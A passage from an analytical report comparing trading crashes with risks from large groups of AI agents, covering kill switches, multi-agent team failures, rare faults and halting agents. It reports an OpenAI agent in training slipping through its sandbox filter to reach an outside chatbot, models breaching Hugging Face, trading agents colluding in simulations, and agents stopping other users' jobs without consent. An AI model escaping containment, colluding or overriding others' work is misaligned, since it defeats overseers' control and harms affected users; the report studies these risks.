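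Some controls that AI agents lack are already compulsory for other trading programs. The US market access rule requires order limits, and EU rules require firms that use trading algorithms to have a kill switch. But Wang and Saxena cite a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting the models' failures.

At the Jackson Hole meeting of central bankers in August 2026, the economist Markus Brunnermeier argued more broadly, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), that AI agents can learn how people think, while people may be unable to understand or predict the agents. Prices could then become harder to interpret, and central banks could be at a disadvantage when they communicate with markets. Brunnermeier proposes simpler central bank rules, less deliberate vagueness and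 separate markets that keep a human fallback. Separate markets could keep working if the agents failed, but past crashes suggest that selling spreads between linked markets, so the fallback would need buyers with enough money of their own.

Kohli proposes a warning measure that supervisors could calculate from AI agents' total trading, market volatility and an estimate of price impact. Platforms could add up their clients' trades in encrypted form, so no firm would have to reveal its own. In 240 simulated economies with different settings, the measure explained 56% of the variation in later agent-driven falls when tested on cases not used to fit it, while the AI companies' market shares explained none. Those economies come from the same model that suggested the measure, so the measure still needs a test on real trading data, which would require brokers to identify AI agents' orders.

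## Which lessons from trading carry over to AI agents in other fields?

Several groups of researchers have used the Flash Crash to warn about what could happen when large numbers of AI agents interact, even though most of these agents do work other than trading shares, such as writing software, ordering supplies, booking appointments and answering e-mails.

### The case for the comparison, and a sceptic

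*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides the failures of groups of AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Trading has examples of each. In the Flash Crash, firms separately paused trading, which emptied the market even though none of them wanted that. HFTs fight over the same outdated offers, and trading programs in simulations have learned to collude by holding back their trades, without communicating.

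*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) adapts the Flash Crash case study from Hammond and colleagues, saying that fast algorithms did not cause the crash but are widely acknowledged to have contributed to it. It cites the journal version of Kirilenko's paper, which no longer concludes that they contributed. The case study also predicts that AI agents would have more flexible ways to exploit a disturbed market than the algorithms of 2010, and might cause a disturbance on purpose. In a simulation, Dou's planning programs did something similar by pushing up a price and then selling together.

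In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) expect markets of AI agents to develop "high-frequency negotiation", the bargaining equivalent of high-frequency trading. They think the danger depends on a market's permeability, meaning how easily trouble can pass from it into the ordinary economy. In a permeable market, a flash crash among agents could cost people money.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats the 2010 flash crash as a precedent for a gradual loss of control over AI, because prices collapsed in minutes but markets had taken years to become dependent on software. The point about slow dependence is sound, but the paper's figure of almost $1 trillion in lost market value is less useful because the market recovered most of it within about 15 minutes.

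All these works rely on an event whose cause researchers still dispute. The quant fund losses of August 2007 are a better precedent for agents that act alike, and Knight Capital's 2012 software failure is a better one for a fault in a single company's agent.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) argues that risks depend on the field, and that the interactions behind the collapse of a whole financial system probably won't occur anywhere else. On this view, anyone who applies a lesson from trading to another field has to check that the new field has the features that caused the trouble. The paper gives a hypothetical example of one that does, an electricity grid in which trading agents herd and make prices swing.

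Suppose 100,000 homes have batteries that start charging at 5 kilowatts as soon as the electricity price falls below the same threshold. Together they immediately draw 500 megawatts, about the output of a medium-sized power station. If each battery instead starts at a random time within four hours and charges for one hour, the peak is about 125 megawatts. Kohli's proposal to spread out the thresholds of AI advisers works the same way. The stakes differ, though, because a blackout can't be reversed the way an exchange can cancel a bad trade.

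Agents can also interfere with each other where there is no price. In an experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), each of nine agents could send a request to resource A, send one to resource B, or wait. A group finished all eight of its jobs only if at least six agents chose A and at least two chose B. When each agent in a group received a different random number, requests to A hardly changed (158 of 216, compared with 160 without the numbers), but choices now varied within groups, and nine of the 24 groups finished all their jobs.

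On average, 6.6 agents per group chose A, almost exactly the number a group needed, so the total alone would not have revealed a problem. If each agent had picked A at random with the same frequency and B otherwise, about 13 groups would have succeeded, so the numbers only partly reduced the agreement among agents.

### Five features of trading

The table shows whether other kinds of work share five features of trading that affect how failures spread and how people contain them. The entries are judgements about typical cases, and companies differ.

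| Feature of share trading | Coding agents | Purchasing agents | Office agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared price links everyone | No, though many projects use the same software packages | Partly, for goods whose prices change with demand | No, though people share calendars and budgets |
| A venue can impose a halt | Partly: the owner of a code repository can freeze changes | Partly: a marketplace or payment company can block orders | Partly: an employer can cut off accounts |
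| Someone can cancel the transaction | Usually for code, by restoring an older version; not for leaked data | Often, through refunds | Yes for a calendar entry, no for an e-mail that someone has read |
| Accounts identify who acted | Usually, unless the agent shares its user's account | The buyer, but not whether a person or an agent chose | Often not, if the agent works under an employee's name |
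| Losses fall on whoever acted | Partly: the software's users also suffer | Mostly | Partly: clients and patients may suffer |

The biggest difference between trading and other fields is that traders share a price. Through that price, one fund's sales set off sales by other funds in August 2007, whereas a coding agent's mistake does not force other coding agents to repeat it. Outside markets, correlated errors will therefore often add up without setting off more errors.

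Errors that AI agents share can be worse than unrelated errors. Suppose agents build login pages for 10,000 companies, and 1% of the pages have a security hole. If every hole is different, an attacker has to find 100 of them to break into all the affected companies. If the agents all made the same mistake, the attacker only has to find one. Recovery is also harder than in a market, where a low price attracts buyers, because a security hole attracts mainly attackers and stays open until someone fixes it.

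An exchange can stop a trading program it doesn't control because the program needs another party to trade with and finds one through the exchange. A coding agent can delete files without anyone else's agreement. Purchasing agents are closer to trading programs, since every purchase needs a seller and a payment.

### Groups of agents with a job to share

Two studies from late 2026 tested what happens when several agents work on ordinary tasks. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving all users with a team in which each user had their own agent, while the users competed for a scarce resource. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5, as a percentage of the best possible result for the first two resources and as the percentage of successful bookings for the clinic.

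| Scarce resource | One agent for everyone | One agent per user | One agent per user, with a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget for 4 to 16 researchers | 64% | 30% | Above the single agent with 4 or 8 users, when a lead ranks jobs by value |
| Time to test and merge software changes before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 97%, when a lead and all agents know the priorities and the lead drops the last change |
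| Appointments at a fully booked clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 95.3%, with firmer booking instructions |

Agents in these teams often failed by doing too little, unlike traders who all rush to sell. In the computing-budget test, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Paliskara and colleagues think no agent took responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most. Because they built the scenarios so that the users' wishes conflicted, the results don't show how often real teams fail.

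GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a company that judged agents by the group's total would prefer the ones that interfere. An exchange doesn't let one trader cancel another's orders, and a shared computing system could likewise block agents from changing other users' jobs without consent.

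The remedies are harder to apply between companies. A lead agent can rank jobs for colleagues who share a budget, but an agent that told competing companies what to buy and at what price would be running a cartel.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied agents that work for the same employer and share a goal. In their main test, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and spend at most $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 patients in the test group, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them, the minimum needed to reach 95%, would already bring the average cost to $1,445, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

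A manager agent and eight programmer agents, all running Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, built programs that detected sepsis at a rate about 59 percentage points lower than programs built by a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 but only about 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In another task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A company can't predict how safely a team will behave by testing one agent alone, or by testing the team on a different task. Saxena's mixed price-forecasting markets showed the same problem.

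Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice the harm or try to fix it. Once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, the single agent's advantage over the team, averaged across models, shrank from 24 percentage points to 4. An AI model labelled the behaviours with access to each run's outcome, which may have made their link to the outcomes look stronger. In the recommender task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

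Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, let it change any agent's code, and have the manager write down the safety requirements first. All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' agents may respond differently. Because the remedy relies on a common manager, it would have suited Knight better than the competing funds of August 2007, which had none.

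### Average performance and rare faults

Companies can compare AI agents much faster than investors can compare funds. Suppose one agent completes 82% of its tasks and another 80%. After *n* tasks each, the difference between their measured success rates has a standard deviation of

√[(0.82 × 0.18 + 0.80 × 0.20)/*n*] = √(0.3076/*n*)

The true difference of 0.02 equals two standard deviations when *n* is about 3,100, which takes about three days at 1,000 tasks a day per agent. Meeting the same standard takes 400 years in Scholl's example of an investment fund. Even with 3,100 tasks per agent, the measured gap would fall below two standard deviations about half the time by chance. A customer who wants an 80% chance of a clear answer needs about 6,000 tasks per agent.

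Suppose the better agent also has a fault that destroys a customer's records once in 100,000 tasks on average. The probability of seeing the fault at least once in *n* tasks is 1 − 0.99999ⁿ, which is only 3% after 3,100 tasks and reaches 95% after about 300,000.

| Who is comparing the agents | Tasks per agent per day | Time to see the two-point difference | Time to see the fault with 95% probability |
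|---|---|---|---|
| One customer | 1,000 | 3 days | 10 months |
| A large customer | 20,000 | 4 hours | 15 days |
| A developer that sees all its customers' tasks | 1,000,000 | 5 minutes | 7 hours |

If a completed task is worth $10, the faulty agent earns an extra 20 cents per task on average before counting the fault, or $20,000 over 100,000 tasks. The other agent is the better choice if the fault costs more than that. After a three-day trial, however, a customer will almost certainly have seen the advantage and not the fault. If the damage falls on someone else, the customer may choose the faulty agent even after learning about the fault.

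By this arithmetic, competition among AI developers could favour average performance while the risk of rare disasters goes unnoticed. This is an inference that no study has tested. A developer that delays a release for three months to look for rare faults gives its rivals three months of sales, and few customers can tell what the delay achieved. A trading firm that pays for automatic stops is at a similar disadvantage when its rivals go without them.

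There are also reasons to expect better. As the last row shows, a large developer could find the fault within hours of release if its customers report what happened and someone recognizes that the reports describe the same problem. Testers can create conditions likely to cause a fault instead of waiting for one. A single public disaster may also lose a company more customers than a slightly better success rate would win.

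The calculation also assumes that the fault occurs randomly and independently. Knight's broken counter did no damage for seven years because nobody had switched on the old code, so millions of ordinary orders would not have revealed it. When many agents run the same model, one unusual event could trigger the same fault in all of them before anyone has learned from the first case. Sharing reports between developers and testing whole groups of agents would help more here than running longer trials of one agent.

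### What a halt can undo

OpenAI has published some of the most detailed accounts of halting AI agents outside finance. On 20 September 2026, one of its agents in training found a gap in the network filter of its sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, a failure much like that of Knight's position limit. Staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

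OpenAI has since described, in *Control Room*, a central system that connects to every research job that runs a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. Output also stops if the system itself fails. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) combines halts with monitoring and tighter isolation, and the company now trains its most capable models without live internet access. OpenAI models had also breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in July. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that the breach showed isolation alone could not contain highly capable models.

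The 35 seconds begin only when a person or program decides to stop the job. At Knight's average pace of $2.5 million a second, stopping the router 35 seconds after the fault began would have left the firm with positions of about $87 million instead of more than $6 billion. But Knight's staff took 45 minutes to stop it, and OpenAI's agent had been online for 12 minutes before the alert. Detecting faults faster and having a rule for when to stop without further discussion would probably save more time than cutting the 35 seconds to 10.

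A halt stops an agent, but reversing what it has already done requires a separate measure, such as an exchange's power to cancel trades or a backup of deleted files. Stopping OpenAI's agent could not take back the questions it had already sent. A halt also can't make a leaked password secret again or stop a program that the agent has started on someone else's computer. It can even create new problems, since an agent stopped while moving a company's records may leave them split between two places.

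Stopping an agent may also affect people who depend on it. In the clinic test by Paliskara and colleagues, the software running the experiment retired any agent that gave five empty replies in a row. When patients called back, 75 calls went to retired agents. At least 63 of the 1,045 urgent patients were among the callers, and none of the 63 got an appointment by the deadline. Few outsiders depend on a research job from minute to minute, so Control Room can stop everything when in doubt. A hospital would need a person or another agent ready to take over.

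The AI Kill Switch Act, which US lawmakers introduced in July 2026, would let the Homeland Security secretary order a company to slow down or shut down a dangerous AI system. Stan cites a Bloomberg report on why this is difficult. Large models run in data centres around the world that are designed to keep working when one part fails, and the developer may not control all of them. Anyone can also run a downloadable model on their own computers, where the developer can't shut it down. Banks, online marketplaces and code repositories could still refuse an agent's payments, orders or changes without controlling the model, as an exchange can refuse a firm's orders, but they would need to know which accounts the agent is using.
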